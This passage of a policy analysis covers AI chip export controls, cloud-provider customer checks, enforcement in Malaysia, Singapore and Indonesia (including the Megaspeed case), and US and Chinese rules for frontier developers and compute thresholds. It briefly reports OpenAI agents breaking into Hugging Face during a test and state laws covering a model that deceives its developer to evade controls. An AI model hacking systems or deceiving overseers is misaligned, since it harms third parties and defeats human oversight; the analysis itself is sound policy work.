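BIS also says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. It bases this on its older licence requirement for chips shipped "for" a covered company, which it reads as including any data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

The two controls cover different data centres. If an operator has 200 H100s and rents 150 of them to a Chinese company, the older control applies because the company uses most of the site, but the operator is far below the threshold in the newer control, section 744.24. If it has 100,000 and rents out 1,000, only section 744.24 applies. If it has 1,500 and rents out 700, neither control applies.

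BIS's reading has some merit, because "for" is wider than "to", and a data centre that an operator builds around one Chinese tenant is, in an ordinary sense, for that tenant. But BIS had given the opposite advice about cloud services in 2009 and 2014, and it did not withdraw that advice when it adopted the control in October 2023. In May 2025 it treated training for Chinese firms as a warning sign, which would be odd if such training were already forbidden. It then supported a bill to give it the power it claims to have already. National Law Review sarcastically compares the claim to discovering a kitchen appliance that had supposedly been there for years.

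A company facing a fine for an old deployment could argue that it had no fair notice of the ban, and prosecutors would have to prove that it broke the law wilfully. BIS would have a reasonable case against a seller who knew in 2024 that a data centre was being financed, designed and reserved for one Chinese company, but a poor one against an operator that relied on the published advice. Even a doubtful claim gives BIS some bargaining power, because a company that wants a licence next year has a reason to cooperate over what it did in 2024.

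### Enforcing the rule abroad

A foreign operator with no assets in the United States can ignore a fine from BIS, but BIS can cut off its supplies. The preamble mentions the Entity List and temporary export bans for foreigners who take part in evasion. This threat is serious for an operator that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips, but much weaker for one that has bought all the hardware it needs and expects to close in three years.

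The rule also depends on records that local law may protect. A customer's contract may forbid the operator to disclose who owns the customer, and privacy law may restrict what the operator can pass on about individual shareholders. The operator could then have a good legal reason for not answering its supplier, but its silence would still count as a red flag under the rule. It would have to choose between the confidentiality it owes its customers and its supply of chips. Southeast Asian governments have begun to collect some of this information themselves, and an operator would find it easier to comply with a demand from its own government.

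Private companies do most of the checking. The server maker questions the data centre, the data centre questions its customers, and BIS may see the answers only if it asks for them or receives a licence application. Nobody has to tell BIS when a customer begins a large training run.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

A 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues would have compute providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers, which is similar to the work banks already do against money laundering. Like banks, compute providers can see their customers' activity without always knowing its purpose.

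Section 744.24 adopts only part of the proposal. The provider must know who its customers are and who controls them, and must turn some away unless it has a licence, so it acts as a record keeper and an enforcer. But the rule does not require it to protect customers' models from theft, and the only thing anyone clearly has to state about a workload is that a system described as a recommender system really is one. Heim and colleagues were concerned with dangerous models regardless of who trained them. Under the US rule, however, a reckless Canadian developer can rent 50,000 chips in Norway without the provider having to tell BIS what they are for.

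The practical case for enforcing controls through cloud providers is that there are few large ones, and anyone who needs thousands of chips for months has to sign a contract and pay a noticeable bill. A provider can also act during a training run, long after any export licence for the chips was issued. But this approach works badly for a developer such as Google DeepMind, because the provider checking the training run would belong to the same corporate group as the developer.

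Customers object that cloud companies would learn too much about them. Records of who rents how many chips, and when, are commercially valuable, and several of the largest providers train models that compete with their customers'. Foreign customers may also worry that the records will end up with American intelligence agencies. Regulators could reduce these risks by applying the checks only above a high threshold and limiting what providers may collect and how long they may keep it. The US threshold of 758 H100s is low for this purpose, and since suppliers have to ask about all of a data centre's customers, the questions will cover many firms that have no connection to China or to advanced models.

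Providers also have a limited view of what customers run on their servers. They can usually recognise a large training run, but they cannot tell whether the model is learning to write advertisements or to find security flaws. Some customers use confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted so that even the server's owner cannot read it. This protects hospitals and banks, but it would equally protect a developer who wanted to conceal what a model was being trained to do.

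A customer that expects to be watched can also divide a job among several accounts or providers. Detecting this would require comparing the providers' records, and neither BIS's rule nor any other law described so far gives a government that task. The customer checks are still useful because they cover ownership, which a provider can investigate without looking at the workload. They are much less useful for judging whether a training run is dangerous, because a regulator would need information from the developer to do that.

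## The duties of countries that host data centres

Unlike the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Malaysia can inspect a data centre in Johor without anyone's permission, and it can pass a law requiring the operator to hand over its customer list. But no treaty obliges it to use these powers on AI compute, so a host state's duties to control it come almost entirely from its own rules. Malaysia had very few such rules when its data-centre boom began, and has been adding more under American pressure since 2025.

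### What Malaysian law covers

Malaysia controls exports mainly through the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which applies to a list of sensitive goods. In June 2025, after reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train a language model, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) said that AI chips were not controlled goods under the Act. According to Malay Mail's *Miti reviewing trade compliance, probing Chinese firm’s alleged use of Nvidia AI* (2025), the ministry also said that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions within Malaysian law and that Malaysia was neutral on unilateral sanctions.

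A month later the ministry changed its position. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) announced on 14 July that anyone sending such chips out of Malaysia or through it needs a permit. The legal basis is section 12 of the Act, a catch-all for goods that are not on the list. It requires people to notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that somebody will misuse the goods or use them for a restricted activity.

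The announcement goes further than the section as MITI describes it, because it requires a permit for every shipment, whatever the exporter knows or suspects. A trader charged under the rule could argue that a ministry can't use a press release to extend a duty based on suspicion to every shipment. MITI might answer that the announcement itself gives every exporter grounds for suspicion. Adding the chips to the list would settle the question. MITI described the permit rule as a way to close gaps while it reviewed whether to add them.

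Malaysia's permit rule applies only to chips leaving the country. The investment bank MIDF told clients that the rule would have "zero impact" on data centres using their chips in Malaysia, according to The Sun's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips or make operators disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling as local AI sector*. Nvidia goes further than Malaysian law by requiring its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

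In the running example, the Singapore company could therefore bring 10,000 chips into Johor and rent them to the Chinese-owned firm without telling MITI who the firm was. It would need a Malaysian permit only if it exported the chips.

Nobody in government can say how common such arrangements are. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026) cites industry and government sources who estimate that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, leases about 90% of Johor's computing capacity. Some of that capacity is ordinary processors for running TikTok rather than AI chips, so neither figure measures how much AI compute Chinese companies use there.

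### The Megaspeed case

Speedmatrix is a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the US suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. YTL denies that its data centres helped to transfer chips to Chinese customers, and says it supplied only space, power, cooling and connectivity.

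The United States had the most information and had it first. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June, according to a government statement reported in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, but BIS took another 17 months to add the company to the Entity List. By then, the case had become a scandal because Nvidia's chief executive had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed whom some US officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the spying allegation. The Treasury Secretary publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

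Singapore's police began their own investigation in February 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026), Singapore says it learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the June inspection. Its police were investigating whether servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. They needed records from Supermicro, the American supplier, which gave "limited cooperation". They asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help several times from September 2025 and say they got little. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over the declarations. They warned her for playing down her role in the company and returned her passport, and she left the same day. Their investigation of Megaspeed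 and six other people continues.

Malaysia seems to have known the least. On 10 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no formal request from abroad. Three days later his ministry, MITI, said it had never cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reports that the ministry did know Speedmatrix rented space in Malaysian data centres and imported its own servers, and that ministry officials had visited those sites during routine monitoring.

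The Malaysian and Singaporean governments' accounts seem to conflict. Malaysia's Prime Minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request about Megaspeed, while Singapore says it sought information from the countries where the servers ended up. The police may have asked informally, or about another company. According to records from the data firm Sayari, an Nvidia circuit board arrived for Speedmatrix in November 2025, five months after Nvidia had blacklisted Speedmatrix's parent company. Speedmatrix may have bought the board before the blacklisting, or from a reseller. Malaysia does not require an import licence for such hardware, so officials did not have to ask how Speedmatrix obtained it.

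In November 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. The six included Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata; Speedmatrix; and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Apex had financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its computer equipment as collateral. BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but MITI says the company is not Malaysian, and The Business Times identifies it as an Indonesian subsidiary.

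Malaysia's investment agency is advising data centres not to host or serve any of the seven. An operator that ignored this advice would risk American penalties but perhaps not Malaysian ones.

Each government was looking for a breach of its own law, and together those laws leave a large gap. Singapore could prosecute a false declaration, and Malaysia could prosecute an export made without a permit after July 2025. But if Speedmatrix had run chips in Johor for Alibaba without anyone lying about it, neither country had an obvious law against that. Until November 2026, it was doubtful whether the United States had one either.

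On 1 December, Johari told Malaysia's Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked the US government for a list of Nvidia's data-centre customers so that customs officers can register the equipment and watch for re-exports, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

Malaysia's admission is odd, because import declarations to customs normally name the importer. Perhaps the declarations do not distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, or nobody has gone through them. CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* reports that a researcher at the think tank CSIS Indonesia has urged the Indonesian government to examine its own data on chip imports. Malaysia could do the same without waiting for a list from Washington. The list would still be useful, because Malaysian officials could compare it with the declarations to look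 for undeclared chips.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure rules

A draft Malaysian law would require data-centre operators to disclose to the government where each site is, who runs it, who its largest cloud customers are, how many AI chips it imports and how much electricity it uses, according to The Business Times' *因美国将部分公司列入黑名单，马来西亚将向数据中心发出警示* (2026). Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are already operating. The Digital Ministry expects to put the Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill before Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. BIS's 90-day deadline for existing services falls in February 2027, so Malaysian operators will probably have to meet BIS's requirements before their own government's.

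The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports Johari as saying that operators will have to declare only chips under US export control. This limits paperwork, but it ties a Malaysian duty to a list that BIS can change without consulting Malaysia. If BIS stopped controlling a chip, operators would no longer have to declare it, even though it could still train the same models.

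Customer information will be harder to get than chip counts. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Many also run colocation sites, where tenants bring their own hardware and the operator may not know who uses it. YTL describes its Johor business as colocation. If the New York Times is right about Alibaba, a disclosure duty on YTL alone might have revealed only the name Speedmatrix. The law would have to bind tenants as well as building owners.

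### Singapore's use of fraud law

Singapore does not enforce American export controls either. According to Chua's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers that likely contained*, its foreign minister told Parliament in 2025 that it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral measures, though it does enforce multilaterally agreed controls. Its prosecutors have used fraud law instead. Section 424B of the penal code punishes fraud with up to 20 years in prison, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs* (2025).

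The main case concerns the Aperia group of Singapore companies, which bought servers from Dell, Supermicro and Asus. Prosecutors allege that the group's former chief executive and two colleagues falsely told these suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. They charged three Aperia companies in July 2026. The companies and the former chief executive are contesting all the charges, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. In November prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*.

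Singapore's fraud law punishes the false statement, so a prosecution depends on somebody having asked who will use the servers. Suppliers ask largely because US export law gives them reason to. If a Singapore company truthfully told Supermicro that its servers were for a Chinese tenant in Johor, and Supermicro sold them anyway, Singapore would have no deception to prosecute. Still, fraud law carries heavy penalties, is familiar to the courts, and does not require Singapore to adopt American policy on China.

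Singapore also receives less of Nvidia's hardware than the company's billings suggest. Buyers there accounted for 22% of billings in one quarter, but the government said in February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Singapore is more often the buyer's home state than the chips' host state. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025, when he asked the United States and Malaysia for information about the Aperia servers.

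Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, now wants a mechanism for sharing information so that "America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He gave no details. Under such a mechanism, Singapore would supply evidence and the United States would decide whether anyone had broken its law.

### Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

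Indonesia has asked more of operators than Malaysia plans to, but has not made it compulsory. On 27 November its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, urged data centres to learn who their customers are and what they use the computing power for, according to *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026). Her ministry calls this principle "Know Your Customer's Workload". She announced no penalty for operators that do not comply. The government has otherwise chosen to discuss with the US government how the licences will work.

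Banks have more immediate power over Indonesian operators. Zankore, a cloud venture that Nvidia is developing with Nokia and the telecoms company Indosat, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September. Its lenders now want to know whether the chips can lawfully be shipped to Indonesia and whether Zankore may rent them out remotely. Zankore has not yet drawn any of the money, according to The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny of Asia AI data* (2026). A lawyer quoted in the article expects data centres to start asking customers to report changes in ownership and use. But because lenders are concerned with repayment, they will check for a US licence without assessing whether a training run is dangerous.

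Indonesia's part in the Megaspeed case is unclear. The police say the FBI asked them to investigate suspected smuggling. According to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026), a senior official told The Straits Times that officers had searched the local subsidiary and found server racks but no AI chips, whereas the police say they have not searched anything yet.

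Mondaq's *Thailand Data Center Entry Kit* (2026), a guide for investors, described Thailand as having no hardware controls of its own, in contrast to the double burden on Chinese-affiliated companies in Malaysia. In November a Thai vice minister promised to scrutinise data centres that import high-end chips and to act against any that re-export them, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026). By then Nvidia had told server makers not to deliver orders to Thailand and its three neighbours while it worked out how to comply with the new US rule.

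In Brazil, the debate has mostly been about competition. The software association ABES objects that Brazilian cloud companies must wait for US licences while American companies' local subsidiaries do not need them, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026). The government has set up a task force to measure the effects.

### Agreements between governments

A host state can also bargain for chips directly. The United Arab Emirates did so in May 2025, when it and the United States announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones, protect US technology from diversion, and invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In return, it gained the prospect of buying many more advanced chips. In November 2025 the Commerce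 Department authorised G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements.

Governments have announced the quantities and the general promises, but they have published few of the detailed security terms, such as who may inspect the buildings and what happens after a breach. Other states therefore cannot tell how strict the Gulf conditions are or ask for the same ones.

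The Gulf remains subject to American control despite the deals. According to Holland & Knight, the UAE has an exemption from the new licence requirement. This is better treatment than a local company in Malaysia gets, but the exemption depends on a list of preapproved companies that the US government can shorten.

Malaysia's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States covers trade in general. The two governments signed it in October 2025 and published the text. Under Article 5.1, after the United States notifies Malaysia of an import restriction on a third country, Malaysia may adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree a timetable for dealing with a shared security concern. Article 5.2 covers alignment with US export controls, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. Malaysia mainly got relief from tariffs,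 and a year later BIS still put it on the list of five countries that need licences.

An opposition member of parliament has asked whether Malaysia would have to impose sanctions on China, its largest trading partner, if the United States did. MITI had already said that Malaysia would need to act under Article 5.1 only on matters of shared concern. Export controls are more awkward, because MITI still says that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. In practice, it has reconciled the two positions by making its own rules, such as the 2025 permit requirement, that have some of the same effects as the American ones.

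Singapore plans to negotiate trusted access to advanced chips for its companies. Besides investment, it can offer American investigators company records and bring its own prosecutions.

### Could Malaysia have known?

*Chip diplomacy* (2026), an editorial in The Jakarta Post, warns that Indonesia could become "collateral damage" in the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Malaysian ministers have a similar complaint, and it has considerable merit, because the controls are American and the United States holds the records of who received the chips. "How do they expect us to enforce," Johari asked in Parliament, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*. When the November rule took effect, his ministry had not issued an official notice about it because it was still waiting for Washington to explain the rule. Singapore's experience suggests that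 a host state that investigates cannot count on American help.

But Malaysia had been warned. Gao and Hawkins reported in *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure* that by March 2025 Washington had asked Malaysia to make sure servers reached the data centres they were meant for, and that the trade minister at the time had promised tighter controls. About 20 months later, his successor could not say who was importing the chips. Meanwhile, data-centre investment had grown from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion (about $23 billion) in the first half of 2026, nearly 44% of all the investment Malaysia approved in those six months. Malaysia might have lost some of that investment to Thailand if it had asked Chinese tenants difficult questions.

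On smuggling, Malaysia can fairly blame a lack of data, because its customs officers would struggle to trace a diverted chip without serial numbers and sales records from Nvidia or BIS. But Malaysia did not need American help to find out who was renting chips inside the country, because Parliament could at any time have required operators and their tenants to disclose this. The charge that Malaysia profited from not asking about rentals is largely right, even if no minister set out to protect smugglers.

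Malaysia broke no obvious rule by not making enquiries. Renting chips to Chinese companies was legal there, and Anwar still rejects any condition that would bar Chinese companies from investing. International law also gives the American complaint little support, because a state's duty of due diligence concerns harm to other states' rights, and evading US export policy is not in itself such a harm. Using a model running in Johor to attack another country would be such a harm, and Malaysia could hardly claim that it had no reason to make enquiries after its own minister had told Parliament how little it knew.

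The missing information is already costing Malaysia money. Bankers told The Straits Times in November that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stopped until the US government clarified its plans. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports an estimate by the bank CIMB that the US restrictions could, in the worst case, take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's economic growth in 2027. The planned disclosure law should reassure some lenders, because MITI would know how many controlled chips each site had imported and who its largest customers were, but the law would not require anyone to tell MITI what those customers were training.

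## Rules for the companies that train frontier models

A developer's home state is in the best position to learn about a training run. It can order the company to hand over test results and security plans, and it can punish executives who refuse, even when the training happens on chips abroad. International law leaves the home state largely free to decide whether to do any of this. Developers' existing duties come from domestic law, which differs greatly between the United States and China, the two countries that are home to nearly all frontier developers. Some US states require developers to plan for catastrophes and publish the plans, while China mostly checks the answers models give the public.

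### California, New York and Illinois

No federal statute specifically regulates frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. Tam reports in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 and that Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting.

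Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It must publish a report on each such model at release and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use of its models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

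By mid-2025, state bills commonly centered on requiring developers to publish safety plans, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted a shift away from liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on this approach. The weakness of the approach is that each developer writes its own standard, so a company that promises little can easily comply. California can fine a company that breaks its promises but cannot block a model.

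The incident-reporting rules also have a gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that state definitions of an incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July injured nobody and were in a test that prompted them to attack computer systems, so OpenAI could argue that California law did not require it to report the break-in.

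Utah nearly joined these states. Its HB 286, which had a 10^26 threshold, cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Voluntary review in Washington

The federal government has intervened in model releases without a statute. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday reported that participation would be voluntary, and the order states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

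According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration finished its review framework in early August but did not publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to release it.

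The Center, a think tank that opposes Trump on most issues, is right that OpenAI could hardly treat such a request as optional after what had happened to Anthropic. But a licensing system normally has a published standard, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. This one has no published standard or right of appeal, so companies cannot know in advance what would satisfy officials, and foreign governments cannot rely on a review whose criteria they have not seen.

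The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, is at least public. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

- technical controls, including monitoring during training and checks that models do not hack other systems
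- an internal team that tests whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form the teams and hire the auditors, Reuters reported on 3 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has decided what they should check. The Accord appoints no government auditor and prescribes no common test, and the companies will develop the standards together. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as telling companies to police themselves. The Accord should still produce some useful evidence, because an outside auditor can find failures that a company has overlooked, but it gives nobody a legal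 remedy if the company then ignores those failures.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills, none of which is law, would replace these arrangements with binding duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Schiff introduced his bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

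| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | New office in the Commerce Department | New office in the Commerce Department | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for bigger companies (July text) | Release of an advanced model | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model |
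| Power to block | Emergency orders (July text) | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue emergency orders |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, has the most detailed published text. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill divides developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to report incidents and publish information about the models it deploys. A company with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. A company with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion would have to hire an "independent verification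 organization", a private body licensed by the government, to assess its precautions continuously.

A verifier would assess whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that the model contributes to at least $1 billion in damage or to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. If the verifier found that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, with a right to a hearing and judicial review. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. Under the July text, a federal official could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe only through this process, which would probably have ruled out a repeat of June's export controls on that ground.

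Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval for every release of an advanced model, even if nobody had found a particular danger. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government staff test models before the developer used them internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require developers to stay within limits on capability growth or development inputs, and to maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

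The main obstacle to earlier federal proposals was their override of state law. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on model development for three years (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress removed the override (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). The July FRONTIER text still barred new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan replaced this with a "federal floor", which displaces only weaker state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Jacobs also calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,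 2026).

The remaining dispute is about who should do the testing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers, arguing that the government cannot simply pay CAISI to run adequate tests because they do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counters that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent. The Institute has the better argument on independence, since a verifier paid by one of about five possible customers has a reason to be lenient. But the Institute also warns that a government testing requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with each release. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act without funding it, evaluators would either delay every model or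 approve models they had barely tested.

### What China requires

China's binding rules apply once a company offers a service. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the provider cannot launch the service until the regulator has registered the model. Reviewers look at the training data and at whether the model refuses to answer a long list of forbidden questions, many of them political.

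The Measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory in Hangzhou could therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it. The Chinese-owned firm in the running example would not have to register its model either, because it trains in Malaysia and sells to Europe.

The closest thing to a binding rule on development is a 2023 regulation on research ethics, which requires expert review of some projects, such as highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. It has no compute threshold and does not specifically target frontier models. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 identifies the risk that people could lose control of AI systems, but it is guidance, so developers are not legally required to follow it.

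China therefore has a routine legal power to keep a model from the public, which the US federal government has only improvised, but China uses it mainly to control content. American state laws address catastrophes but don't include such a power. The Chinese government could probably stop a domestic training run informally. Other countries cannot count on that, because no published rule requires it to look for dangerous runs.

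### Why the 10^26 line is losing its value

Many of these laws use training compute as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, and an outsider can compare the estimate with chip rentals and power bills. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and it imposes extra duties on the model's provider. GPT-4, the leading model when the EU was negotiating the Act, used about twice that much compute, according to outside estimates.

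President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, above every model known at the time, so that it would apply only to the next generation. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act adopted the same number. So did the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would require testing by the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legislators wanted the threshold to identify models that deserved closer scrutiny without imposing paperwork on everyone else.

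That depends on the most capable models also using the most training compute. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

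Anthropic remains a frontier developer under California's SB 53 if it has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations, but the law's release reports and safety framework cover only "frontier models", meaning models above that same threshold. Anthropic could therefore train one of the world's most capable models with less compute and lawfully release it without the report that a less efficient competitor would have to publish for a worse model. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but another developer might not.

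A developer's model could also fall below the threshold through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, keeps it internal, and uses it to teach a smaller model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which it sells. The law would clearly cover the large model, but it would cover the small one only if the large model's training compute counted towards the small one's total. The July FRONTIER text counts the original run and later fine-tuning, but does not mention the training of a separate teacher model.

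A worse fault in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is that it lets the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The regulator therefore cannot respond when smaller training runs produce equally dangerous models. This restriction would make sense if the danger lay only in ever-larger runs.

Lowering the threshold could bring in many more companies, including plenty whose models are nowhere near the frontier. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that run would cost about $140 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $14 million, which far more companies can afford. If training keeps getting more efficient, the lower threshold will eventually fail too.

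### Other ways to choose who is covered

**Capability.** A law could apply to any model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. This comes closest to what legislators fear, but no one can test a model until it has been trained, and it may perform worse in a test than in use. Vague wording is another problem. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A model can already exceed most people at mathematics yet fail at something a child can do, so a court would struggle to decide when the ban applied. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have covered models that met a threshold of 10^26 operations and either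 had broad capabilities or were designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations. It also asked officials to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years. The review was a good idea, but a dangerous model below the threshold would still have fallen outside the law until Congress acted.

**Cost.** The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down any system whose training cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. As prices fall, the threshold in FLOP will rise, even as more efficient methods reduce the compute a developer needs. Spending is easier to check than danger, but companies have some freedom in deciding which costs belong to which model.

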